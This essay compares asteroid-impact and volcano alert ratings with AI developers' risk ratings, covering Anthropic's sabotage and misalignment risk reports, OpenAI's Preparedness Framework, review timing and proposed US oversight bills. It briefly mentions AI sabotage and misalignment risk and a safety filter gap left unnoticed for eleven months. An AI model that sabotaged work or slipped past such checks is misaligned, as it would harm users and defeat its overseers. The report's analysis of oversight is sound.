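An asteroid's possible positions on the day it could hit the Earth form a long band through space, and the chance of impact is roughly the share of the band that the Earth covers. Each new observation shortens the band, so the chance rises as long as the Earth is still inside it. Once an observation rules out the part that contains the Earth, the chance drops to zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this rise and fall as a well-understood pattern.

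A simple model reproduces the numbers surprisingly well. Suppose the band has 2,048 slots, each as wide as the Earth. The asteroid is equally likely to be in any of them, and the Earth occupies one. The chance of impact is 1 in 2,048, or about 0.05 percent. Now suppose each round of observations tells astronomers which half of the remaining band the asteroid is in. Half the time it is in the Earth's half, and the chance of impact doubles. Otherwise the chance falls to zero. The average of the two outcomes is

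½ × (2 × current chance) + ½ × 0 = current chance

| Slots left | Chance of impact, if the Earth's slot is still among them | Share of asteroids that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.05% | All |
| 128 | 0.8% | 1 in 16 |
| 32 | 3.1% | 1 in 64 |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1 in 256 |
| 1 | 100% | 1 in 2,048 |

Six doublings raise an asteroid's estimated chance of impact from 0.05 percent to about 3.1 percent, the peak for 2024 YR4. Of the asteroids that reach that level, 31 out of 32 will still miss.

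Real observations don't cut the band exactly in half, and positions near its middle are more likely than those at its ends. But for any honest estimate, the average of tomorrow's possible figures still equals today's figure. If astronomers expected tomorrow's figure to be higher on average, they would already have reason to raise today's.

Astronomers can still correctly predict that the estimate will probably rise. Suppose it is 1.3 percent, with an 80 percent chance of rising to 1.5 percent after the next observations and a 20 percent chance of falling to 0.5 percent. The average is still 1.3 percent, because the possible fall is much larger than the possible rise. This kind of evidence usually produces a run of small increases followed by one large drop, and that pattern doesn't mean that anyone hid or exaggerated the danger.

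The model also implies that the chance of an honest estimate ever reaching some higher value is at most the current estimate divided by that value. If the estimate is now 1.3 percent, the chance that it will ever reach 5 percent is at most about one in four.

### What a forecaster could have said in January

NASA's specialists made forecasts of this kind. In mid-January Farnocchia told the agency's planetary defence office that the estimate had a 70 percent chance of passing 1 percent. By the rule above, that forecast was consistent only if the estimate was already at least 0.7 percent, which is within the range that the three groups gave about a week later. On 22 January a colleague, Paul Chodas, thought the figure could reach 4 or 5 percent "before (hopefully) dropping to zero". On 4 February Farnocchia showed other astronomers simulations of how the estimate might change. In the worst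 case it passed 20 percent, but it was likely to drop below 0.1 percent by the time the asteroid faded from view in spring.

NASA gave the public a vaguer version. When the estimate was 2.3 percent, NASA's page of updates, *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*, said that astronomers might rule out an impact but that the probability might also continue to rise. Both statements were true, but the page didn't say how likely either outcome was.

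On 29 January a forecaster could have said that the chance of impact was 1.3 percent, and that this figure might well rise for several weeks but would most likely be close to zero by May. The forecaster could have added that the figure had at most a one in four chance of reaching 5 percent and a one in 15 chance of reaching 20 percent. It would also have helped to say how unusual the case was. Asteroids of this size hit the Earth about once in 5,000 years, so Farnocchia estimates that one should reach a 1 percent chance of impact about once in 50 years.

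According to Borzych, reporters commonly asked why the probability kept changing. Publishing a forecast would have answered that question before the changes came, though some newspapers would probably have put the 20 percent in the headline. Researchers could use a survey to test whether such a forecast also makes readers less anxious.

### How NASA judged its own communication

Borzych calls the episode "generally a public relations success" and credits open, accurate information and a consistent message from NASA and ESA. ESA advised European colleagues to give the known facts, avoid speculating, and point out that a 1 percent chance of impact is a 99 percent chance of a miss.

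NASA held back at first to avoid dramatising an estimate that would probably fall. ESA published more, and sooner, which gave a few news outlets the mistaken impression that NASA wasn't engaged. NASA staff needed approval from senior managers even to summarise figures already on the agency's websites. Borzych passes on a suggestion that NASA approve some basic facts in advance, such as the current probability, Torino level and rough size, so that staff can post them at once.

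Maps caused the worst confusion. NASA asked outside groups not to publish maps of the strip of the Earth where the asteroid might land, because such maps leave out all the places in space where it might pass harmlessly. An amateur published one anyway. It was fairly accurate, but a newspaper redrew the strip across several countries it had not originally crossed, and smaller papers copied the mistake. NASA had a good reason to withhold a map, but doing so left reporters without an official version to check against.

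Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship at the NASA office that led the response, interviewed 36 specialists and reviewed about 900 emails and dozens of news articles. This is good evidence that reporters mostly got the facts right, but much weaker evidence that readers understood them, because Borzych did not survey the public.

The review is more critical of communication among astronomers. The level 1 rating was public by the end of December, but many of the people who measure asteroids' size and composition don't monitor the ratings and heard too late. Radar could have resolved the uncertainty early, but the Goldstone radar in California had only until about 29 December to try, and its operators didn't know the asteroid was important. The larger Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico, had it not collapsed in 2020, could have reached within a week the precision that took other telescopes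 months. NASA has since experimented with automatic alerts at level 1. A low rating that hardly concerns the public can therefore be very useful to specialists who could gather better evidence.

### Four reasons for a changed rating

The rating of the asteroid 2024 YR4 could change only because astronomers learned more about it. Ratings of other hazards also change for other reasons, and those changes call for different reactions.

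| What changed | Example from an older scale | Is the danger different? |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | New observations of 2024 YR4 | No |
| The hazard | A hurricane's winds strengthen | Yes |
| The surroundings | More people move to a low-lying coast | The hazard is the same, but the risk is greater |
| The scale | The National Hurricane Center widened Category 4 in 2012 | No |

Anthropic's ratings of misalignment risk show how hard it can be to tell these reasons apart. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rated the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible" in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In April 2026, Anthropic still rated the risk very low for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but higher than for earlier models. The hazard had changed because the new model was more capable. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", citing greater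 uncertainty, so that rise came from a change in the evidence.

Anthropic (2026) also made a clerical correction between these two changes. The summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had described alignment risk as "low", and on 25 June Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match the body of the document. Someone who read only the uncorrected summary in June and the new rating in August would have seen "low" both times and missed the increase. Publishing a short reason with each change, such as "new evidence" or "more capable model", would make the sequence easier to follow.

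A hazard can also change after a model's release, because new tools let the same model do more. A chatbot that gains a web browser and a place to run code may be able to carry out an attack it could previously only describe. OpenAI says Astra can break into well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so Astra's rating already assumes some tools, and better ones could make the model more dangerous. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed for this by requiring a full reassessment after six months of accumulated improvements to an already trained model.

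Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can have a similar effect. In 2025, Fortune reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had complained on X that the company's revised framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. If a developer tests only the original model, the rating may not describe the version people use.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says that the company may adjust its requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

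Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning behind the clause. Suppose 100 people a year want a model's help with an attack, and only OpenAI's filters stop them. Then a rival releases an equally capable model with no filters, and 90 of them use it. OpenAI's filters now stop only the other 10, so relaxing them would do less additional harm than before, but the total danger has risen sharply. People who heard only that OpenAI had relaxed its requirements might think the danger had fallen.

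Critics thought the clause invited a race to the bottom. Gary Marcus told Fortune it showed that competitive pressure, rather than safety, was governing OpenAI's decisions. The four conditions partly address this concern, because OpenAI would have to announce the change and stay more careful than the rival, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. If every company followed the same rule, the whole industry could also settle just above the standard of its least careful member. The clause may not last, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

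Under the clause, a model rated High would still be High, and only the required safeguards would change. This is right, because a rival's release doesn't make OpenAI's model any less capable. Anthropic similarly promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the Risk Report. Anthropic also promises that if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that it could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, though not necessarily delay.

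Scale revisions are the rating changes that readers can most easily mistake for news about a model. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated AI research, which depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. Suppose AI tools double the pace of research, but other obstacles halve it, so overall progress stays the same. Under the new wording, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect self-reinforcing acceleration. That choice is reasonable, but a reader who thought the threshold measured how much AI helps researchers would need to reinterpret every "not crossed" rating after July.

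### How often do companies review their ratings?

NASA's computers recalculate an asteroid's chance of impact whenever new observations arrive. A full assessment of an AI model takes far longer, so companies have to decide when to do one.

Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, and lengthened the interval to six months because the shorter one encouraged frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. Since February 2026 it has promised a Risk Report every three to six months. Two kinds of event require an additional analysis of a single model between reports:

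- Anthropic publicly releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed.
- Anthropic determines that a model it is using internally could pose significantly greater risks than those models, from misalignment or automated research. It then has 30 days to publish.

The second rule matters because a company's most capable model may never go on sale. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic did not plan to release.

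Even so, the regular reports can be out of date. Each covers the situation on a chosen date up to 30 days before publication. A change the day after that date might not appear until the next report, which could come six months after the last one, so readers could wait almost seven months to learn of it. The August 2026 report covered the situation on 15 July. As *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out, that was before the release of Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that a month's delay would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while.

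Anthropic's system cards fill much of this gap for new models. In September, the card for Fable 5.1 repeated the August rating of misalignment risk and explained why. OpenAI also ties its reports to launches, but a launch prompts a report only if the company decides that it warrants one. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying that it was not a frontier model (one of the most advanced). The speed of its reviews is also a problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

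Reviews roughly keep pace with major releases but are less likely to catch changes in between. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap in one of Anthropic's filters that went unnoticed for eleven months and led the company to change its rating for chemical and biological risk. More frequent reports would have helped only if someone had checked the filter. A fixed interval works best as the maximum time between reviews, with earlier reviews whenever a company adds powerful tools, discovers a failed safeguard or learns of a serious incident.

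More reviews also won't help much if the tests are poor. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become too easy for Claude Opus 4.6 by early 2026. The company therefore based its judgement about automated research mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Repeating the survey every month would track their opinions more closely, but it would not replace a test that could distinguish between models.

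### Where the comparison with asteroids fails

The reassuring end to the 2024 YR4 story depended on there being one possible collision on one known date. Once the band of possible positions no longer included the Earth, the danger was over. (The asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon rose to 4.3 percent by June 2025, but the Torino scale covers only the Earth.)

Tests of an AI model can seldom show that the risk is zero, because the model can go wrong in many ways and on any day. If a model completes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. At 10 million uses a day, that would still allow 3,000 failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Even in its more reassuring reports, Anthropic does not rate the risk as zero. In early 2026, it rated the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6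 as "very low but not negligible".

AI companies therefore can't tell the public to expect a worrying rating to disappear, as astronomers usually can. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated research was "becoming increasingly difficult". Further tests might make a rating more reliable without lowering it.

AI companies are also still building the hazard they rate. An astronomer who expects next month's estimate of the impact probability to be higher, on average, should raise the estimate now. The same applies to a company rating a single finished model under fixed conditions. But a company can rate its current models "low" and expect a higher rating next year without contradiction, because next year's rating will cover models that don't exist yet. Because the company builds the models, it can also prevent an increase by delaying a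 model or improving its safeguards, whereas astronomers watching the asteroid 2024 YR4 could only learn more about it.

Astronomers also had time to wait. On 5 February 2025, with the chance of impact still rising, the international group that plans asteroid missions decided it was too early to recommend one. It planned to review the decision in late April or early May, when the asteroid was due to fade from view and astronomers would have nearly all the evidence they could get before 2028. The possible impact was almost eight years away. An AI company that postpones a decision until the evidence is clearer has no such date to plan around, and people may already be using the model.

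## Who should set the level, and should it tell people what to do?

The astronomers who calculated the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth did not have to decide whether to send a spacecraft to deflect it. Volcanologists can rarely separate assessing a hazard from deciding the response so clearly. When they raise a volcano's alert level, airlines may reroute flights and officials may close roads or evacuate people, so volcanologists disagree about whether scientists should set the levels at all. AI developers separate these roles even less, because the same company usually defines the scale, rates its own model and decides whether to release it.

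### Three national systems

Rising magma cracks rock, pushes up the ground and releases gas. Scientists at volcano observatories measure these changes and compare them with the volcano's past behaviour to choose an alert level. The level can rise weeks before an eruption, whereas the Volcanic Explosivity Index can rate an eruption only once it has started.

Countries have designed their volcanic alert levels very differently. *Volcanic Alert Levels vary across the world*, a page from the World Organisation of Volcano Observatories (WOVO), says that only the colour code for aviation has an international standard, because volcanoes, monitoring and people's needs vary so much. Scientists in Alaska introduced that code in 1990, after ash from Redoubt volcano stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747, which fell 4 kilometres before they restarted. The scientist who proposed the code, quoted in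 Fearnley and Beaven's *Volcano alert level systems* (2018), said that colleagues at a staff meeting expanded the four colours into a six-by-six grid "so as to satisfy everyone". They went back to four colours after the meeting.

| | United States | New Zealand | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Normal, Advisory, Watch, Warning | 0 to 5 | 1 to 5 |
| What a level describes | Volcanic activity and the hazard it poses | Volcanic activity | The area in danger and what people should do |
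| Who sets it | The scientist in charge of the observatory, usually by consensus | Volcanologists at GNS Science, a research institute, who vote | Officials at the Japan Meteorological Agency, using published criteria |
| Top level | A hazardous eruption is imminent, under way or suspected | Major eruption | Evacuate |

The American volcano alert system dates from 2006, when the US Geological Survey (USGS) replaced the scales its observatories had developed locally. It has a second set of levels, the aviation colours, for ash in the air. Neither set includes instructions on what to do. When a level changes, the observatory telephones the main agencies in a fixed order, so that officials can ask why before it sends the written notice.

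*Challenges and Benefits of Standardising Early Warning Systems* (Potter, Scott and colleagues, 2017) describes how New Zealand revised its volcano alert levels in 2014. Researchers interviewed 19 scientists and 13 people who used the levels, and watched scientists set them during real crises. The old system had separate definitions for frequently active and reawakening volcanoes, so the same number could mean two things. A frequently active volcano also could not be rated above level 1 until it erupted. The new system has one set of definitions and an extra level for heightened unrest. The researchers had also suggested basing the levels on the risk to people, but the people they consulted liked this option least, apparently because risk is so uncertain. Emergency managers said they relied more on talking to a scientist than on the level itself.

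Japan's volcanic alert levels include instructions. At level 2 people must keep away from the crater, and at level 3 from the volcano. At level 4 residents prepare to evacuate, and at level 5 they leave. *Volcanic warnings based on appropriate evaluations of volcanic activities* (Takagi and Yamasato) explains that a council for each volcano works out these responses in advance. The council, which includes local governments, the Meteorological Agency and volcanologists, agrees on eruption scenarios, hazard maps and evacuation areas. In a crisis, the agency's officials only have to judge which level the volcano has reached.

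### Papale's case against scientists setting levels

Paolo Papale, a volcanologist at Italy's national institute for geophysics, thinks that scientists should stop using alert levels for dangerous volcanoes near cities. The argument that Papale, in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, published in 2017 runs as follows:

1. A volcano's condition has no natural steps, so dividing it into levels is not a scientific finding.
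2. The levels are useful only because people act when they change. This is true even if the scale never mentions action, because it would be unreasonable for officials to take major action unrelated to a change of level.
3. Scientists who change a level therefore trigger action, which makes them decision-makers in practice.
4. Decisions about what a society should do are political, and most countries give that job to officials.
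5. Scientists should therefore give officials probabilities and leave any levels to them.

Papale also objects that levels suggest more knowledge than anyone has. The definitions of the levels use words such as "elevated" and "moderate", which leave scientists free to decide what counts, and announcing "level 3" with confidence hides the scientists' doubts.

Volcanologists can estimate the probability of an eruption with an event tree, which splits the path to an eruption into stages. Suppose a volcano is restless, with a 40 percent chance that moving magma is the cause and a 20 percent chance that such magma would erupt within a week. The chance of an eruption that week is then 8 percent. Volcanologists used an event tree in a 2014 exercise for Campi Flegrei, a volcano on the edge of Naples, and updated the probabilities daily as simulated readings came in.

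Officials can then compare the probability with the cost of acting. In the simplest version, evacuation is worthwhile when

probability of eruption > cost of evacuating ÷ loss if people stay and the volcano erupts

If evacuating a town would cost $300 million and an eruption would cost $15 billion in lives and property that evacuation could have saved, the threshold for evacuating is a 2 percent chance of eruption. An official who valued the lives more highly and put the loss at $30 billion would evacuate at 1 percent. The two officials could agree on the chance of an eruption and still disagree about evacuating, which is why Papale wants to keep the probability separate from the value of what the volcano threatens. Papale also cites a more elaborate version that allows for the time an evacuation takes. In a reconstruction of Vesuvius in 1631, that version gave a threshold 13 percent lower,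 and officials would have ordered the evacuation six days earlier.

Papale allows exceptions where action is cheap. If a detour costs an airline $10,000 and losing the aircraft would cost $1 billion, the detour is worthwhile when the chance of losing the aircraft is 1 in 100,000. That decision doesn't require a careful forecast, and pilots need a simple message fast. The same applies to a volcano with few people nearby, because moving them costs little and officials can do it on weak evidence. Papale also accepts that simple levels help small observatories teach people about volcanoes.

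The second premise is the weakest. American officials told Fearnley and Beaven that they used a change of level mainly as a signal to read the reports and bring in staff. A scientist who prompts that response makes a much smaller decision for society than one whose change of level leads to a town's evacuation. Papale's argument is therefore strong for Japan's level 5 and weak for an American Advisory, which fits the exceptions.

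Probabilities wouldn't keep politics out completely either. A scientist who knows that officials will evacuate at 2 percent could be tempted to report 1.9, just as one might now hesitate to raise a level. The estimates can also be very wide. If the chance of magma in the example were anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, and the chance that it would erupt anywhere from 5 to 35 percent, the combined chance would be anywhere from 1 to 21 percent. That range includes the 2 percent threshold, so officials would still face a difficult choice, but they would know how uncertain the scientists were, which a level would not show.

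### What scientists consider when they set a level

Carina Fearnley conducted 93 interviews between 2007 and 2009 to study how scientists at the five American observatories set levels in practice. She spoke to the scientists and the people who used their warnings, including emergency managers, aviation officials and park managers. The rules required scientists to judge only the volcano's activity, but Fearnley found that nearly all of them talked about risk (*Standardising the USGS volcano alert level system*, 2011).

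In 1997, earthquakes shook the area around Mammoth Mountain, a Californian ski resort, a few days before a World Cup downhill race. The scientist in charge was close to raising the volcanic alert level but waited a few hours, and the activity subsided. The scientist told Fearnley that the race was not the deciding factor, but that it was one of the "insidious kind of things that inevitably influence what you decide". Raising the level could have hurt the town needlessly, but failing to warn people before an eruption could have done far more harm.

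Costs to airlines also influenced some scientists' decisions. Many airlines reroute flights when the aviation colour reaches orange or red, and the extra fuel is expensive. A scientist in Alaska said that some erupting volcanoes stayed at a lower colour because they seemed to pose no significant risk to aircraft. This complicates Papale's exception for aviation, because scientists who expect to cause many unnecessary detours feel pressure to be sure before raising the colour, even though a detour costs little compared with an aircraft. Other scientists insisted that they would set the right level regardless of the cost to anyone.

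The interviews are good evidence that scientists think about consequences, but they can't show how often this changed a level, and they cover only one country. Researchers in New Zealand saw something similar. When activity was close to a threshold, knowing what a level would trigger led some scientists to hold back, because they thought officials would overreact, and led others to vote to raise the level as a precaution.

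Tying an alert level to evacuation can also make it a less accurate guide to what the volcano is doing. At Sinabung in Indonesia in 2013, scientists did not declare the highest level even when ash rose 7 to 10 kilometres, because people on the ground were in little danger. They waited until a lava dome was likely to collapse. This was sensible for an evacuation order, but anyone who took the level as a measure of activity would have underestimated the eruption.

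### The case for more conversation

Papale and Fearnley agree that social pressures affect alert levels, but they draw opposite conclusions. Papale wants to keep those pressures out of scientists' work. Fearnley and Beaven think this is impossible, because scientists can't give useful warnings without knowing what officials have to decide. They say officials need information that is scientifically sound, relevant to their decisions and produced by a process they regard as fair. A probability sent from an observatory might meet only the first requirement.

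A Forest Service official complained that when Mount St Helens became restless in 2004, people debated the wording of a statement while land managers waited to hear that something had changed. Scientists wanted to be certain before issuing a formal warning, but the observatories' users preferred uncertain news to none. Emergency managers would ask scientists what they would do if they lived in the area.

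Fearnley and Beaven therefore recommend regular meetings and jointly written plans, so that each side understands the other before a crisis. At Long Valley, the volcanic area that includes Mammoth Mountain, these meetings and plans gave local officials a sense of how worried the scientists were, which helped them interpret the levels. Fearnley and Beaven also suggest a simpler scale that shows how urgently people should pay attention.

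Papale, like Fearnley and Beaven, wants scientists and officials to build trust and a common language well before a crisis, and all three agree that scientists shouldn't decide non-scientific questions. They disagree about whether scientists may consider social consequences when they choose a level. Papale's rule makes it clearer who is responsible if something goes wrong. Fearnley and Beaven's approach better describes how people behave in a crisis, but an outsider would find it hard to tell whether an agreed level reflected the volcano's condition or concern about the tourist season. Publishing the scientists' assessment separately would solve much of this problem while still letting scientists and officials discuss the level.

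### How often do levels rise in time?

Volcanologists have compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013. The results were poor.

| What happened to the alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It did not rise | 75 | 39% |
| It rose only after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| It rose, then fell again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| It rose beforehand, but not far enough | 28 | 14% |
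| It rose beforehand to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Even if near misses count as successes, scientists raised the level appropriately before fewer than one in five eruptions. The rate was about 30 percent for larger eruptions. It was 43 percent at volcanoes with several seismometers and other instruments, compared with 14 percent at those with only one or two seismometers. Better instruments might therefore help more than a better scale.

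Winson and colleagues concluded that observatories worry too much about raising levels early and should raise them "freely" despite considerable uncertainty, so that people can act. Papale quotes this advice as proof that changing a level is really a way of triggering action.

The case for raising levels freely depends on how one counts alerts with no eruption. These made up about a third of all alerts, and the researchers treated them as appropriate because the volcanoes were restless. This made 55 percent of alerts appropriate, but counting them as false alarms would lower the figure to about 21 percent. An alert can be right even if no eruption follows, since a one in five chance of an eruption is enough to justify one. But if every such alert counts as appropriate, the results can't show whether observatories are raising levels too often.

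Takagi and Yamasato do count them against the forecasters. Between December 2007 and March 2025, Japan had 69 periods in which the agency issued a warning or a volcano erupted without one. There were 14 warnings followed by an eruption, 45 warnings with no eruption and 10 eruptions with no warning beforehand. They score the results with

threat score = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms + misses) = 14 ÷ 69 = 0.20

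and describe this as consistent with the worldwide figure of 19 percent. The two numbers measure different things, however, because the worldwide figure ignores false alarms. The closer Japanese equivalent is the share of eruptions that came after a warning, which is 14 out of 24, or 58 percent. Japan paid for this with about three false alarms for every hit. Most were probably cheap, since the agency declared level 2, which usually affects only the area around the crater, 95 times, and levels 4 and 5 only twice each.

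Japan's system failed worst in September 2014, when Mount Ontake erupted while at alert level 1 and killed 63 people. The agency had not raised the level because the warning signs were weaker than before the previous eruption, in 2007. At the time, the official keyword for level 1 was "normal", which the agency later replaced with a reminder that the volcano is active. Telling people what to do can make a wrong level more dangerous, because climbers may take no restriction as permission.

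After Ontake, the agency revised its criteria and began publishing them. For example, if the daily number of earthquakes peaked at 60, 70 and 30 before a volcano's three past eruptions, the agency would set the threshold at 30. Officials now have less freedom to let a ski race influence them, and outsiders can check whether they followed the rule. But about half of the volcanoes with alert levels have no recorded eruption to learn from, and even a well-studied volcano can behave in a new way. Mount Asama erupted twice in August 2019 without its usual signs. Takagi and Yamasato describe a new criterion that would have raised the level 75 hours before the first eruption, but they chose its thresholds by trial and error to fit those two eruptions, so it still needs to be tested on another eruption.

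### One national scale or many local ones?

The USGS adopted one scale in 2006 because aviation was moving to a common code, federal emergency policy had become more centralised after the attacks of September 2001, and different states needed consistent terms. Fearnley found that the single scale let staff help at another observatory without learning a new one, and gave reporters and federal officials only one set of terms to understand.

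People in different places understood the common terms differently. An Alaskan pilot who saw that Kīlauea in Hawaii was at orange expected ash and a possible diversion, but landed normally. Kīlauea was erupting with so little ash that only low flights close to the volcano were restricted. Orange can mean either that a volcano may soon erupt or that it is already erupting without much danger. Alaskans had mostly learned the first meaning and Hawaiians the second.

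The scale also left out local hazards. People near Kīlauea needed warnings about volcanic gas, and towns below the Cascade volcanoes needed warnings about mudflows, which can happen without an eruption. Several observatories therefore ran separate warning systems. Fearnley concluded that the national scale worked largely because scientists kept using their own plans and telephone lists alongside it. However, the interviews took place within three years of the change, and Fearnley had no measure of whether warnings had become more or less effective.

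A common scale best suits people who deal with many volcanoes, such as pilots, while a local plan best suits people who live beside one. Even for a single volcano, Popocatépetl, Mexico uses seven levels for officials and shows the public only three colours. Similarly, a regulator or large customer comparing AI models would benefit from common definitions, while a hospital or laboratory needs to know what a rating means for its own systems.

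### When the developer does everything

Papale's first three premises fit AI well. AI capabilities have no natural steps either, as Anthropic found. OpenAI dropped its two lowest levels because they triggered no action. The people who decide whether a model is High or Critical therefore help decide which safeguards it needs and how soon the company can sell it. If the model could cause thousands of deaths, they are also deciding for people who have never used it.

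The remedy is harder to apply to AI. Volcanologists can base probabilities partly on past eruptions, but AI assessors have no comparable record of catastrophes. They can still report what a model did in tests, how sure they are and what they couldn't test, and leave others to decide whether the model is safe enough to release.

AI companies separate these jobs to some extent. At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. But everyone involved works for a company that benefits from a release. A volcanologist earns nothing extra when a volcano stays at Advisory, though even they might think of a ski race when setting the level. An AI developer could gain or lose billions of dollars depending on the rating. The incentive doesn't always favour a low rating, since a high one can advertise how powerful a model is, but either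 way it makes the company's rating weaker evidence for everyone else.

### Outside reviewers and government testers

Anthropic's policy promises outside review of some of its Risk Reports. The reviewers should have no major conflicts of interest, see the report with few or no redactions, and publish their criticism. METR showed how useful such review can be when it pointed out that Anthropic's judgement about automated research rested mainly on a staff survey, thin evidence that readers could not have known about from the rating alone.

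However, Anthropic chooses the reviewers and isn't bound by their conclusions. A reviewer who finds the argument weak can say so publicly, but can't change the rating or delay the model. The review also covers only the evidence that the company collected, unless the reviewers have the time and access to run their own tests.

Government testers can contribute knowledge that companies lack, including secret information about weapons and foreign hackers. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have tested some models before release since 2024, under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI also arranged government tests of Astra before rating it Critical. In these arrangements the government advises, but the company sets the level and decides what to release.

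Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would change that. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, which the news site Transformer published in December 2026.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let the regulator block a dangerous model, but would not set binding federal safety standards for developers to follow.
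- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to others, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

The MONITOR Act would change the default most. If the government can only block a model, it has to find the danger in time, whereas under an approval rule the developer has to wait until the government is satisfied. An approval rule is safer if regulators are competent and quick, but it could hold back many harmless models if they aren't.

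The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would have a continuing dialogue with the company, similar to the one Fearnley and Beaven describe. They could learn how the company works and hear about problems before they appear in a formal report. They might also come to share the company's outlook, or depend on its staff to help them understand the results. Rotating the evaluators regularly would reduce these risks, as would requiring them to report to someone outside the company.

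All three proposals let the government overrule a company's decision to release a model, but one regulator could end up both assessing the model and deciding whether to block it, which Papale would probably also question. The regulator's evaluators might soften a finding because they fear the consequences, as some volcanologists do. Congress could reduce this risk by having the evaluators publish their findings, with any secret details removed, before a separate official makes the decision.

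### Should developers keep the judgement?

Developers have good reasons to want to judge their own models. They know the models best, and outsiders with less access may underestimate them. For example, Irregular tested Astra under tighter limits than OpenAI did, and a rating based only on Irregular's results might have been lower. Developers also release models quickly, so an agency that took six months to assess each model would often be working on one that the developer had already replaced. Giving more people access to the weights or to dangerous test results would also create more chances for a leak.

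A developer could add that governments have interests of their own. Officials might approve a dangerous model to stay ahead of China, or block a safe one to punish a company they disliked. Fearnley found that political pressure contributed to several changes in Long Valley's volcano warning system in the 1980s and 1990s, which gives this worry some support.

These are stronger arguments for involving developers in the assessment than for leaving them the final decision. A drug company also knows its product best and runs most of the trials, but a regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough for the drug to be sold. Governments can pay for faster testing and require secure access. They can also limit political interference by publishing in advance the grounds for blocking a model and letting the developer appeal to a court.

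In Japan's councils, officials, scientists and local representatives agree beforehand what each level will require, and the agency then applies published criteria. AI could use a similar division of work. Elected governments could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what must happen at each level, so that no one has to negotiate the consequences in the week before a launch. Developers could supply the model and their own tests, and independent evaluators could report whether the model had reached a given level.

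However, Japan's agency could base its criteria on decades of earthquake records, and it still missed the Ontake eruption. AI evaluators have much less evidence, and their criteria would soon need revision. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months. At the rate Anthropic has been revising its policy, any thresholds Congress copied from it now would be about four versions old by then.

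## Do frequent warnings make people stop listening?

An alert level protects people only if they respond to it. Winson and colleagues advised volcano observatories to raise levels freely, and OpenAI and Anthropic treat a model as past a threshold when they can't show that it isn't. Both policies lead to many warnings with no harm afterwards, which could make people stop listening. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect or alarm fatigue, and they disagree about how large it is.

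### Warnings with no harm afterwards

The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. By this count, about three in four warnings are false alarms.

A warning is justified if the evidence at the time made the precaution worthwhile, whatever happened next. In 1976, officials on the Caribbean island of Guadeloupe moved some 70,000 people away from La Soufrière volcano, but the large eruption that scientists feared never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts to balance false alarms* notes that people later judged the evacuation justified.

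A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but, by luck, did not. For example, a tornado might cross an empty field beside a school. Forecasters would count their warning as a success, but parents might remember it as another false alarm. *False alarms and close calls* argues that the official figures misstate how many warnings are false alarms.

Many members of the public draw similar distinctions. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) asked Americans in areas with recent tornado warnings what a false alarm was. Over 80 percent described it as a predicted event that didn't happen, and most of those also said, without prompting, whether such a warning was justified. About 2 percent said false alarms don't exist.

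Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will issue many warnings that are not followed by harm. When they warn of a 5 percent chance, harm follows about 1 time in 20. The table compares this forecaster with one who also announces 5 percent when the true chance is 1 percent.

| Number of "5 percent" warnings | Chance of no harm after any of them, if the true chance is 5% | The same, if the true chance is 1% |
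|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 60 | 5% | 55% |

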